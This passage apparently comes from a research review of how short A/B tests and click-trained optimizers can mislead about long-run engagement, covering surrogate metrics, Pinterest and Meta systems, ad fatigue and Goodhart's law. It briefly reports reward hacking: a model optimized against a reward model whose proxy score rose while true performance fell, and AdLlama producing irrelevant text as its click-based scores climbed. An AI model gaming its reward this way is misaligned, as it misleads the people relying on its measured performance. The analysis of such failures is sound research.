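The absence of harmful launches is weaker evidence than it seems. The two-week predictions were significant for about 13.5% of the versions, or roughly 148, and some of those predictions were of losses. Even if all 148 had been independent launch decisions, finding no reversals would be compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 2%. The uncertainty is larger than that because versions in the same test share a control group. Netflix's sample also contains no tests of ads, prices or notifications.

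Microsoft's finding covers only statistically significant reversals caused by novelty and primacy. In Bing's own test of worse search results, sessions rose for three days before they fell. That test may not have counted because the early rise was too small to be significant.

Companies also tend to stop the tests that could reveal a reversal. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end ordinary tests that show a very large effect in either direction, and they are especially likely to end obviously bad ones early. Kohavi and colleagues saw little value in extending a test that was significantly negative after a couple of weeks. If a change hurts at first but would help later, the company may therefore never find out. When a change looks good, the company launches it for everyone, and without a holdout there is no control group left to reveal a later loss. Netflix's sample includes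 only tests that ran for at least 63 days, so it leaves out any that were stopped sooner.

The workshop's participants thought that public reports exaggerate how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story than a result that stays the same. The well-known cases at Facebook, YouTube and Bing show that reversals happen, but not how often. Many of the paper's authors work for platforms that rely on short tests, which may make them more comfortable with such tests, but they have also seen results that outsiders have not.

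Even a low reversal rate can matter to a large platform. If one test in a thousand reversed, a company running 10,000 to 100,000 tests a year would have 10 to 100 reversals. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce and ask researchers to record how the effects of both major and ordinary changes develop. To count reversals reliably, a platform would have to randomly sample its changes, including those that looked bad, and keep each one running for a year or more, but the paper cites no study that did this.

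An effect can also grow or shrink enough to change a decision without changing sign. On Pandora, the amount of listening lost to extra ads more than tripled over time. In a YouTube test lasting more than four months, more varied recommendations increased the number of daily viewers, and the gain kept growing. The workshop's participants disagreed about how often such shifts would change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects.

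For an ordinary change to an established service, it is reasonable to expect a short test to show correctly whether the long-run effect is positive or negative. That is much less safe to assume for changes that make content more clickable or push people to spend more, and optimizing for clicks and sales is likely to lead to these changes.

### Predicting the outcome from early behavior

A surrogate is a short-run measurement used to predict a long-run effect. The simplest kind is the short-run version of the outcome itself, which Sigerson and colleagues call an autosurrogate. A company that wants to know the effect on sessions over six months can measure the effect over two weeks and perhaps multiply it by a factor from earlier tests. The later effect of Pinterest's badge on daily users was about 36% of the early effect (2.5 / 7), so Pinterest might multiply the early effect of a similar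 feature by 0.36 to predict its later effect.

The workshop's participants found that more complicated surrogates often do no better than an autosurrogate, but they named cases where an autosurrogate works poorly. A metric such as "active this month" has no obvious one-week version. Few people book a trip during any given test, so a travel site needs earlier signs of interest. Early revenue can mislead when it comes at the expense of engagement, as it did after Bing's bug. An autosurrogate may also fail for a new product or a radical redesign.

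Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use two sets of data. The experiment records who got the change and what they did soon afterwards, but it is too recent to show the long-run outcome. Older records contain both early behavior and the long-run outcome, but not who got the change. An analyst first uses the older records to calculate the index:

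index(s, x) = average long-run outcome for people with early behavior s and background x

The background includes only facts from before the experiment, such as age or past use. The analyst then works out the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups:

predicted long-run effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

Suppose that, in the older records, each extra session in the first two weeks predicts 0.8 more active days over the next six months, and each complaint predicts 2 fewer. A change adds 0.10 sessions and 0.03 complaints per person. The predicted long-run effect is

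0.8 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.03 = +0.02 active days per person

Without the complaints, the prediction would be four times as large, at 0.08 days. (These numbers are invented.)

The prediction is correct only under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same background, nothing else that affects the outcome influences who gets the change. Random assignment in an A/B test ensures this. *Surrogacy* means that once the analyst knows someone's early behavior and background, knowing whether that person got the change adds no information about the long-run outcome. *Comparability* means that early behavior predicts the long-run outcome in the same way in the older records and in the experiment. An analyst cannot test these assumptions with the older records and the experimental data alone.

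Surrogacy fails if the change also affects the outcome in a way that the early measurements miss, which *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes as common. Permanent changes are one example. If a site permanently shows more ads, people keep learning to ignore them after a two-week test ends, so behavior during the test cannot capture the whole effect. Athey and colleagues' formula for the resulting error implies that when a change barely moves the early measurements, as in most A/B tests, the error is about as large as the entire part of the effect that bypasses them.

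They use clickbait to show how a surrogate can fail. In records of informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait ad gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks will predict purchases that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index should reduce the error.

Unmeasured differences between people cause another error, as they did in Pandora's records. If people with more free time both browse more and return more often, the index will count some of those returns as effects of browsing and overstate the benefit of a change that increases browsing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-run engagement rises while long-run retention falls.

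The method can still work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job training program in Riverside, California, where a randomized trial had followed people for nine years. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites and compared its predictions with the trial's result, an increase in average employment of 6.4 percentage points. With the first six quarters of data, the index predicted 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, almost twice the long-run effect, because the program's benefits later faded. The index was much less accurate with only one quarter of data, when it predicted 1.1 points.

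*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar result for revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were statistically indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue. Targeting rules based instead on revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing practice.

A surrogate index can also make a prediction look too certain. It captures only the predictable part of people's long-run behavior, which varies less than the behavior itself, so the calculated margin of error may be small. That margin does not include the risk that the assumptions are wrong. The workshop's participants also distrusted complicated indices because managers stop believing an index if nobody can explain why it rose.

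### Learning from past experiments

A company can compare the early and late effects of its past experiments instead of comparing different people in old records. Random assignment keeps differences in people's free time from biasing the results, and the workshop's participants preferred this approach whenever a company has enough long tests. Netflix checked whether a new short-run metric would have led to better launch decisions than its old one, using 123 past tests of changes meant to raise engagement. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company adopted the new metric and has calculated it for 257 tests.

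Expert judgment alone is a poor way to choose a surrogate. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) compares three metrics that experts thought relevant to long-term satisfaction with a large recommendation system against the long-run outcome in 307 A/B tests. In the next table, sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric changed significantly. The agreement score rises when a metric and the long-run outcome both change significantly in the same direction, and falls when they change significantly in opposite directions.

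| Metric | Sensitivity | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert choice 1 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Expert choice 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Expert choice 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Weighted combination of the three | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The first metric agreed well with the long-run outcome but rarely changed enough to be useful. The second changed often but agreed less. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found the same trade-off between sensitivity and agreement. The best combination of metrics depends on the size of the test. A large test can detect small changes in a slow but reliable metric, while a small test needs more weight on metrics that change easily.

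Tripuraneni and colleagues also give a formula for how often a surrogate has the right sign. If q is the correlation between the measured effect on the surrogate and the true long-run effect, and effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, then

chance of the same sign = 1/2 + arcsin(q) / π

Their combined metric had a q of 0.30, which gives about a 60% chance of getting an effect's sign right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This is compatible with the 95% agreement at Netflix because the formula includes every test, however small its effect, while the Netflix comparison counts two insignificant results as agreement. Mistakes about the sign of a tiny effect are common but usually do little harm.

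Past experiments can mislead too. If one group happens to contain more heavy users, its early and late activity will both be high, even if the change had no effect. Across many such tests, early and late results will seem closely related because of luck alone. One remedy is to split the people in each test at random into two halves, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that chance differences in one half do not carry over to the other.

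The past experiments must also resemble the new one. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days of 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. The effects of changes developed differently over time than ordinary activity did, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. A model that predicts activity in week eight from activity in week two may therefore be wrong about how an effect develops.

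Their method finds the past experiments whose early effects were most similar to those of the new one, then uses the later results of those experiments to predict the new one's long-run effects. For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, the relationship between early and late effects differed significantly between the 50 most similar experiments and the rest. The method outperformed the alternatives they tried, but they had only group averages, so they could not compare it directly with a surrogate index built from individual users' data.

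Few companies have enough suitable experiments for this. An analyst needs at least as many long tests as there are measurements in the index, and usually many more. Companies also tend to run long tests on the most important changes or those that looked promising, so they may have little evidence about how well the surrogate works for harmful changes.

### What happens when a surrogate becomes the goal

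A surrogate that predicted long-run effects in past experiments may stop predicting them once people or software try to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a correlation between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends notifications every seven days.

Suppose that changes in past tests which raised activity on day 7 by 1% also raised activity on day 60 by an average of 0.5%. The new notifications raise activity on day 7 by 4%, so the surrogate predicts a 2% gain on day 60. But day 60 comes four days after the eighth notification. Activity that day may be no higher than before, and it may be lower if some people have muted the app. (The percentages are invented.)

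The earlier changes presumably raised activity on day 7 by making the service more useful, which also gave people a reason to return on day 60. The notifications raise activity on day 7 without making the service more useful. If the company had chosen activity on day 63 as its long-run outcome, the ninth notification would have raised that too, and even a two-month test would have seemed to confirm the prediction. Average activity over several weeks would be harder to distort this way.

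Even if nobody is trying to cheat, an optimizer may discover the same schedule by trial and error if a company rewards it for activity on day 7 and lets it choose when to send notifications. Surrogates can also become outdated as the company makes different kinds of changes, and one learned from notification tests may be very misleading for changes in ranking. The workshop's participants agreed that a company can check a surrogate only by running some long experiments, and that even a few are very useful. It makes sense to repeat this check after the surrogate becomes a target, because its earlier success was on changes that were not designed to raise it.

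### Training recommenders on whether people return

A company can also train the optimizer itself on long-run outcomes. The main difficulty is working out which recommendations affected the outcome. A person may see hundreds of images on Pinterest in a week, but whether they return the next week is a single yes-or-no outcome that also depends on their free time, notifications and much else.

In 2025 Pinterest gave credit to images that people saved and later looked at again. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system counts a revisit if someone sees a saved image in their own profile on the same day, or opens it there within six days. People opened about 9% of saved images in that period. By day 9, the share opened each day had fallen to 0.3%, so a longer window would have added little data.

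Pinterest trained its ranking program to predict these revisits and added the prediction to the score of each image:

new score = old score + weight × chance that the person saves and revisits the image

The best results came from a weight 1.27 times as large as the weight on saves. Suppose one image has a 10% chance of being saved and a 1% chance of being saved and revisited, while another has chances of 8% and 4%. If saves have a weight of 1 and everything else is equal, the first image used to win by 10 points to 8. With the new term, the second wins by 13.1 to 11.3. (The chances are invented.)

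Pinterest tested the system for two months in 2025, with about 12 million people in each group. Saves rose by 0.94%, and the number of times people opened a saved image within the seven-day window rose by 1.18%. Total time spent rose by 0.39%, and the company's measure of active users rose by 0.10%. The gain in active users is small but statistically significant. It is better evidence than the correlation that inspired the system, which was that people who revisited an image sooner were more active over the following month. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that active people may just come back sooner.

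A later Pinterest system, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, gives a recommendation credit for what the person does afterwards in the same session:

credit = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ the value of the one after that, and so on. Saves and downloads have a positive value. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and usually lower, so later actions count for less. If γ is 0.9, a save three steps later counts for 81% of its full value. Pinterest also rewards recommendations that interest people in a new subject and penalizes images that people open and leave almost immediately.

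In Pinterest tests that lasted three to four weeks, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. If Pinterest's users change their habits as slowly as people on social media generally do, the tests ended before half of the effect had appeared.

The first version of the penalty shows how easily such training can go wrong. Pinterest applied it when someone left an image in under one second and took no further action. Overall results on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were falling among less active users. The system was also drawing activity away from other parts of the service. Further analysis showed that one second was too long a limit for less active users, who often did something useful after a shorter look. Pinterest lowered the limit for these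 users to half a second and adjusted the strength of the penalty. In a month-long test of the revised version, total time spent rose by 0.35%, people hid and reported fewer images, and the trend in active users was positive for both groups.

The 2025 system may also serve active users better, because they save more images, which gives it more of the revisits it learns from. Its designers suggest using other signs of continued interest for people who rarely save anything.

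These methods lengthen the reward horizon, meaning how far ahead the outcomes in an optimizer's objective reach, but only by hours or days:

| Outcome counted in training | How far ahead it reaches |
|---|---|
| Click | Seconds |
| Later actions in a session (Pinterest, 2026) | Usually the rest of the session, at most the same day |
| Revisits to saved images (Pinterest, 2025) | Six days after the save |

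A six-day horizon misses most of a slow loss. If a change weakens people's response along the curve that Google found for ad blindness, and half of the effect takes 30 days to appear, only about 13% of it will appear within six days. The system could still avoid the loss if early behavior reliably predicts it, but then it depends on a surrogate with all the weaknesses described above.

The people who design these systems also take longer-run outcomes into account. Pinterest's engineers choose the weights to improve retention measures without reducing immediate engagement, and they decide what to launch after tests lasting three weeks to two months. They can therefore reject a version that drives people away within that time, even though the optimizer itself never uses outcomes two months away.

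## Working out when chasing clicks uses up future response

Pinterest's training methods count what happens up to six days after a recommendation. Whether six days is long enough depends on how quickly a message wears people out and how long they stay. A small model shows how these two factors combine.

Suppose a company sends each person one message a day and has two to choose from. On the first day, people click on message A 5% of the time and on message B 4% of the time. Each showing of A makes a person 1% less likely to click on any later message, while B has no such cost. (All these numbers are invented.) After n days, the clicks per person are

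A: 0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) = 5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

B: 0.04 × n

| Days | Clicks per person, A | Clicks per person, B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.656 | 0.560 | +17% |
| 30 | 1.301 | 1.200 | +8% |
| 47 | 1.882 | 1.880 | +0.1% |
| 48 | 1.914 | 1.920 | −0.3% |
| 90 | 2.976 | 3.600 | −17% |

A's daily click rate drops below B's on day 24, but its total stays ahead until day 48. Someone who compares totals after six weeks will still choose A, although A has been getting fewer clicks than B for nearly three weeks.

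Stopping A early does not undo the damage. After 14 days of A, people are 13% less willing to click, so B gets 3.5% instead of 4%. The company gained 0.096 clicks per person during the test and loses about 0.005 per person each day afterwards. Unless people recover, these losses cancel the gain within 19 days.

The result changes if the audience keeps turning over. If each person leaves after 30 messages and a newcomer with no history replaces them, A gets 1.301 clicks per person and B gets 1.200, so A stays 8% ahead permanently. A souvenir shop beside a tourist sight is in roughly this position. Its customers may leave a quarter less willing to respond, but they don't come back.

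### Putting a value on future response

The model becomes more general with a variable w for a person's willingness to respond, which starts at 1. If c is a message's click rate among fresh people and d is the share of willingness that each showing destroys, then

clicks today = w × c

willingness tomorrow = w × (1 − d)

The company wants to maximize a discounted total:

clicks today + δ × clicks tomorrow + δ² × clicks the day after + …

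The discount factor δ can stand for the chance that a person is still there the next day. A company that always sends the same message gets a total of c / (1 − δ(1 − d)) from each new person. With the numbers above, A is better only if δ is below 0.9615, which means people stay for less than 26 days on average. This is well short of the 47 days in the table because, when people leave at random, some stay several times longer than average, and A does very badly with them.

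For a single day's choice, the rule resembles the one for an extra notification. A is worth sending if

extra clicks today > share of willingness lost × all expected future clicks

Here both the extra clicks and the share lost are 0.01, so the company should send A only to people from whom it expects less than one more click.

A deadline therefore changes the best plan. A company that cares about exactly 90 days does best by sending B for 67 days and A for the last 23, which brings in 3.71 clicks per person instead of 3.60. This leaves the audience 21% less willing to respond, but the effect on clicks after day 90 doesn't count toward the company's total. An optimizer that looks 23 days ahead and makes a new plan every morning does worse, because it treats every day as the first of the last 23 and so always sends A.

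People may also recover. If they regain a fixed share r of their lost willingness each day, w settles at r / (r + d) instead of falling to zero, along a curve like the one for Google's learned effects. When r is 2%, A's click rate settles at 3.3%, below B's. When r is more than 4%, A's click rate never falls as low as B's. A ends up behind B only if the eventual loss of willingness exceeds 20%, enough to cancel A's early lead. This condition is hard to meet, and the learned losses that Google and LinkedIn measured were mostly much smaller than the immediate gains.

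Researchers at Criteo, a company that buys ad space on behalf of advertisers, have studied a version with recovery. Heymann, Gilotte and Chan-Renous (2023), in *Repeated Bidding with Dynamic Value*, consider a bidder in repeated ad auctions. Each ad it shows makes the next one to the same person worth less, and the value then returns over time. The best bid is

value of showing the ad now − future value lost by showing it now

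They compared this with a "greedy" bidder that bids the full current value. In one simulation, the value recovered by about 63% in one unit of time. When the same person came up for bidding only once in ten units, planning ahead hardly mattered (it earned 0.045 per unit of time, compared with 0.043 for the greedy bidder). When the person came up ten times per unit, planning earned 37% more, 0.52 instead of 0.38. The greedy bidder had exact information about how tired of the ads each person was, but it earned less because its bids didn't account for how much its next ad would tire them. Simply bidding a well-chosen fixed fraction of the current value earned over 99% of the best possible result.

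A longer horizon helped in a harder simulation too. In *DynamAuction*, Patard, Pla and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated campaigns in which fatigue built up without recovery and purchases arrived late. A bidder that considered only the current auction earned 2.83 per campaign. Planning 10 units of time ahead raised this to 3.94, and planning 35 ahead raised it to 4.21. But the planning bidders had a copy of the simulator, which included the rules for how people tire. Three standard reinforcement-learning programs, which had to learn these rules by trial and error, did worse than bidding a fixed fraction, despite having a longer goal. They earned between 0.71 and 2.97, compared with 3.68 for the fixed fraction.

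Criteo also tested, on live traffic, a correction that shifted spending from people who had already seen many ads to people who had seen few. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (Heymann, Chan-Renous and Gilotte, 2024) reports that the value of the resulting sales rose by about 0.7% while costs fell by about 1%. Short-sighted bidding had therefore lost some value, but only a little, in a system that already accounted for fatigue when predicting each person's response.

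### The conditions for a reversal

In the model, A wins early and loses later only when several conditions hold at once. One is that the same people return often enough for the loss to affect the company. This is true of a newsletter or a social network, which depends on people who come back daily, but not of a locksmith who gets one emergency call from each customer.

For chasing clicks to reduce a sender's future response, people also have to blame that sender. Someone disappointed by a headline may decide to avoid that newspaper, that style of headline or everything in the feed. If they avoid only the style, the newspaper can recover by changing it. If they distrust the whole feed, most of the harm falls on other publishers.

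Chasing clicks uses up future response only when the thing that wins the clicks is also what disappoints people. If A gets 5% because it describes a better offer, d is zero or negative, and the short test picks the right message, though it may understate A's advantage. Bing's longer ad headlines seem to have been an example of this. When useful and misleading messages are equally likely to get many clicks, choosing the most clicked ones does not make the audience's experience worse on average.

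These conditions make the loss real, but an optimizer could still avoid it. It will choose A if its reward horizon is shorter than the time people take to learn. In the model, an optimizer chooses B if it plans at least 24 days ahead and knows how A affects people. An ordinary A/B test that compares totals has to run for 48 days before it favors B. Someone judging a real system can check each condition separately, and if any of them clearly doesn't hold, that is a good reason to expect no reversal of this type.

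### One advertiser gets the click and all of them lose attention

An advertiser may choose A even when it understands the damage and plans far ahead. Suppose ten advertisers share an audience, and people stay for 100 days on average. Each advertiser sends a tenth of the messages, in random order. One advertiser then switches from B to A.

| Who uses A | Clicks per person for the advertiser that switches first | For each of the other nine | Total |
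|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.400 | 0.400 | 4.00 |
| One advertiser | 0.455 | 0.364 | 3.73 |
| All ten | 0.251 | 0.251 | 2.51 |

The advertiser that switches gains 14%, the others lose 9% each, and the total falls. Since every advertiser has the same incentive, all ten may end up using A, with 37% fewer clicks than at the start. None of them can then gain by being the only one to go back to B. This is a commons problem, like overfishing, because each advertiser keeps the whole benefit of its own misleading ad but bears only a tenth of the lost attention. An advertiser that supplied more than about a quarter of the messages would do better with B if the others used B too.

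Television has the same difficulty. A commercial that makes viewers change channel leaves a smaller audience for the commercials after it, but its price does not reflect this loss. *Correcting Audience Externalities in Television Advertising* (Wilbur, Xu and Kempe, 2013) proposes a way to account for this loss when choosing, ordering and pricing the ads in a break.

A platform that sells all the ads on its pages, as Google does on its search results, can make advertisers pay for this loss. Abrams and Schwarz (2007), in *Ad auction design and user experience*, proposed charging each advertiser for the future revenue that its ad destroys. Stourm and Bax (2014), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, compare the charge to a pollution tax and explain how it works in a second-price auction, where the winner normally pays the runner-up's bid. The platform subtracts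 each ad's estimated cost from its bid and ranks the ads by what remains. The winner pays the runner-up's reduced bid plus its own ad's estimated cost.

In the ten-advertiser example, each showing of A reduces the 3.96 future clicks that the platform expects from the person by 1%. If every click is worth $1, the charge for a thousand showings is $39.60. This lowers A's bid from $50 to $10.40, while B's stays at $40, so B wins.

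Stourm and Bax illustrate the effect on profits with ten randomly generated advertisers. In an ordinary auction, the highest bidder offers 6.04 and pays the second price of 5.57, but its ad costs the platform 2.20 in later revenue, which leaves 3.37. With the charge, the winner bids only 4.50, but people slightly like its ad. The platform makes 3.84, including the ad's later benefit, and the winner's profit is 0.75 instead of 0.47.

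The charge does not always benefit advertisers. If the most annoying ads are also the most effective, it can reduce advertisers' profits and drive them to other platforms. Stourm and Bax show that this is less likely when many advertisers compete for the same space. They prefer a charge to a ban because advertisers will make their ads as annoying as a ban allows, whereas a charge rewards them for any reduction in annoyance.

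The harm can come from seeing an ad or from clicking on it, and Bax (2019), in *Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types*, shows how to charge for both:

amount entered in the auction, per showing = (bid per click − charge per click) × chance of a click − charge per showing

An ad should incur a penalty each time it does harm, which means per click for a misleading ad that does its harm on the landing page and per showing for a flashing banner. Google's long-term value score, which includes a blindness cost, has the same structure.

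All of this assumes the platform knows how much harm each ad does, which it has to estimate from long experiments like Google's. *Audited Auctions* (2026) adds that such estimates are expensive and the people promoting a message may know much more about its social value than the platform does.

### When people keep coming back to something they regret

In the cases so far, disappointed people become less willing to respond, which gives the company some reason to avoid disappointing them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a different problem, in which people use a service more even as they get less out of it. In the paper's model, the company wants to make people happy but assumes that those who stay longer must be enjoying themselves.

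In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to visit and would like to see a certain number of items. The impulsive side reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one without asking whether to stop. They call this quality "moreishness" and compare it to eating potato chips from a bowl at a party. If p is the chance that an item has this effect, q is the chance that the person still wants more after an item, v is the value of a wanted item and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, then

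average items per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wants, and the second covers those they see only because they cannot stop. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, so the person wants two items on average. The platform then makes its content steadily more moreish without improving it.

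| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | None, because the person stays away | 0 |

Engagement is highest at the point where the person gets no net benefit from the visit. Slightly past that point, they quit altogether, or go "cold turkey". Before it, they keep visiting because even a net benefit of 1 is better than none. A holdout that measured retention for years would therefore reveal no problem at a p of 0.75, even though people have lost three quarters of their benefit. Good retention is not enough to show that an optimizer serves its audience.

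Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement gives people nearly the greatest possible benefit if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If gripping content is also better content, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they stop doing so. Engagement can also be a poor measure of benefit when people haven't lost any self-control. Someone who needs one short instructional video may have to sit through a series of long ones, which counts as more engagement but has less value per video.

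The platform cannot use visit length to tell these cases apart, so it needs other evidence. It can ask people how long they meant to stay, or suggest a break and see how many leave immediately. It can also count visitors. People with the best alternatives stop visiting first, so longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign.

The model is theoretical and does not estimate how moreish any real service is. It also leaves out learning. People in the model correctly judge the benefit of a visit before they start, so they quit as soon as the benefit turns negative. Real people may need weeks to notice, in which case a short test just past the limit would show longer visits but miss the later departures. Or they may form a habit and keep visiting after the benefit has gone.

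### Why a stronger optimizer may cause more reversals

The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues have rarely seen the results of ordinary product tests reverse over the long term. But those tests mostly compare versions that employees thought reasonable. An optimizer that tries thousands of messages and keeps the one with the most clicks can end up much further from the original message, where clicks may relate differently to later response.

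Suppose a writer can exaggerate a message in steps. Each step adds 0.4 percentage points to the first-day click rate, but the share of willingness that each showing destroys grows with the square of the number of steps. People stay for 100 days on average. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Steps of exaggeration | First-day click rate | Willingness lost per showing | Total clicks per person | Change in total |
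|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0 | 4.00 | n/a |
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.02% | 4.31 | +8% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 0.08% | 4.45 | +11% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 0.32% | 4.25 | +6% |
| 6 | 6.4% | 0.72% | 3.74 | −7% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 2.00% | 2.68 | −33% |

A cautious team that tries one or two steps finds that the short and long tests agree. Every later step still raises the first-day click rate but lowers the total. A record of many tests from the cautious end of the scale would contain no cases where the two tests disagree, and the team couldn't learn from it what happens at step 10.

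This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) work out when optimizing an imperfect measure harder helps and when it hurts. If a message's click rate is the sum of its real usefulness and an error, such as the pull of a misleading headline, the result depends on which of the two has the "heavier tail", meaning that very extreme values are more common. When usefulness does, the messages with the very highest click rates are mostly very useful, and optimizing harder keeps helping. As the error's tail gets heavier, more of the messages with the highest click rates are clickbait, and further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful.

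Nobody has published these two distributions for ads or headlines. Stourm and Bax describe a 2016 study in which researchers divided ads in Yahoo's mobile news stream into four groups by click-through rate. The most clicked group had the highest proportion of highly offensive ads. That fits the pessimistic case, but it does not show whether those ads reduced later response.

The clearest experiment comes from AI training, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized a system against a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that the predicted score kept rising with more optimization, while performance by the "true" standard, a fixed program standing in for human judgment, peaked and then fell. The experiment therefore shows how a flawed measure fails when optimized too hard, but not how real people react over months.

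Competition may push content to extremes even if no single optimizer is very strong. *CHASE* (2026) studies what happens when a whole population of content repeatedly adapts to a ranking, so that each item competes with others that have already adapted. A publisher that makes its content slightly more extreme than its rivals' every month will be publishing much more extreme content after a year.

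Stronger optimizers may not always cause more reversals. The table assumes that harm grows faster than clicks. If each step destroyed only another 0.05% of willingness per showing, ten steps would raise the total by 34%, and a strong optimizer would be right to take them all.

The decline caused by extreme messages may also be easier to notice. At step 10, the click rate falls from 8.0% on the first day to 6.2% on the fourteenth, which an attentive analyst would notice. An automatic system that tracks only the total would miss it, because the total is still 76% above that of the plain message after two weeks and stays ahead until day 81.

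A more capable optimizer also helps when its goal is good. In the auction simulations, the bidders that planned further ahead made more money because they tired people out less. A more capable optimizer with a long horizon could find useful messages that a weaker one would miss. The danger comes from combining a capable optimizer with a measure that leaves out the later loss of response.

No public experiment appears to have varied how widely an ad optimizer searches and then followed the audience for months. A platform could do this by sending one group the most clicked of two versions of each message, another the most clicked of 20, and a third the most clicked of 200. After three months, it would send all the groups the same messages, as in Google's post-period. If the third group then responded least, the wider search would have used up future response, a loss that the earlier click rates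 did not show.

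## Testing AI-written ads and AI sales agents

Most of the optimizers described so far choose among messages that people wrote. A language model can also write new ones, which lets a company search a far wider range of messages for those that get the most clicks or sales. Several companies have trained or adjusted such models on customers' responses and tested them on real traffic. The published trials mostly found short-run gains, but none was designed to test whether the same people respond less afterwards.

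### How Meta trained an ad writer on clicks

Meta's advertising software includes a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types an ad, a language model suggests other versions, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. Meta then shows the more successful versions more often. Meta trained the tool's first model, released in November 2023, to imitate curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

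The training data came from advertisers who had tested several human-written texts for the same ad. The image and the target audience stayed the same, so a difference in CTR came from the text or from chance. Meta collected about 7 million pairs of texts, each shown at least 2,000 times, and marked the text with the higher CTR in each pair as better.

From these pairs, Meta trained a reward model to give each text a score. The scores are meant to satisfy

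chance that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time on pairs it had not seen in training. This figure is low partly because luck decides many of the pairs. At a click-through rate of 3%, a text shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks, and chance typically moves that number by about 8. The less appealing of two similar texts will therefore often get more clicks.

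In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes ads, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring texts more likely. It maximizes the average of

score − β × distance from the starting model − α × length

The distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's word choices have moved from what they were before this step. The numbers β and α set how heavily the training penalizes distance and length. Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

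Even so, the scores kept rising after the ads had begun to include irrelevant or repetitive text. Meta therefore chose an earlier version of the model, with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human judgments. These checks can catch nonsense, but they are less likely to catch a well-written exaggeration that people click on and then regret, because the second reward model was also trained on clicks.

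Jiang and colleagues say the true goal is purchases, but these are too rare to give a usable signal. If, for illustration, 2% of people who click go on to buy, 2,000 showings produce 60 clicks and about one purchase. A model trained on so few purchases would mostly learn random variation.

AdLlama also had only one round of training, on records of ads that people had written, so it never learned from the response to its own ads. The researchers suggest repeating the training with those responses so that the model can discover new kinds of ad. This would probably make it better at optimizing, but its ads could also move further from anything advertisers have tried.

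### Ten weeks of AdLlama on Facebook

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or a model that only imitated curated ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for this relative increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

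Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come because Meta's system had more versions to choose from, rather than because the writing was better. The paper reports clicks and showings but not purchases.

The test could not measure whether viewers grew tired of the ads, because Meta randomized advertisers, not viewers, and the same person saw ads from both groups. Suppose AdLlama's ads disappoint people and make them 5% less likely to click on any ad. CTR then falls from 3.30% to 3.14% for advertisers with AdLlama and from 3.10% to 2.95% for the others. AdLlama still appears to raise CTR by over 6%, although both groups get fewer clicks per showing.

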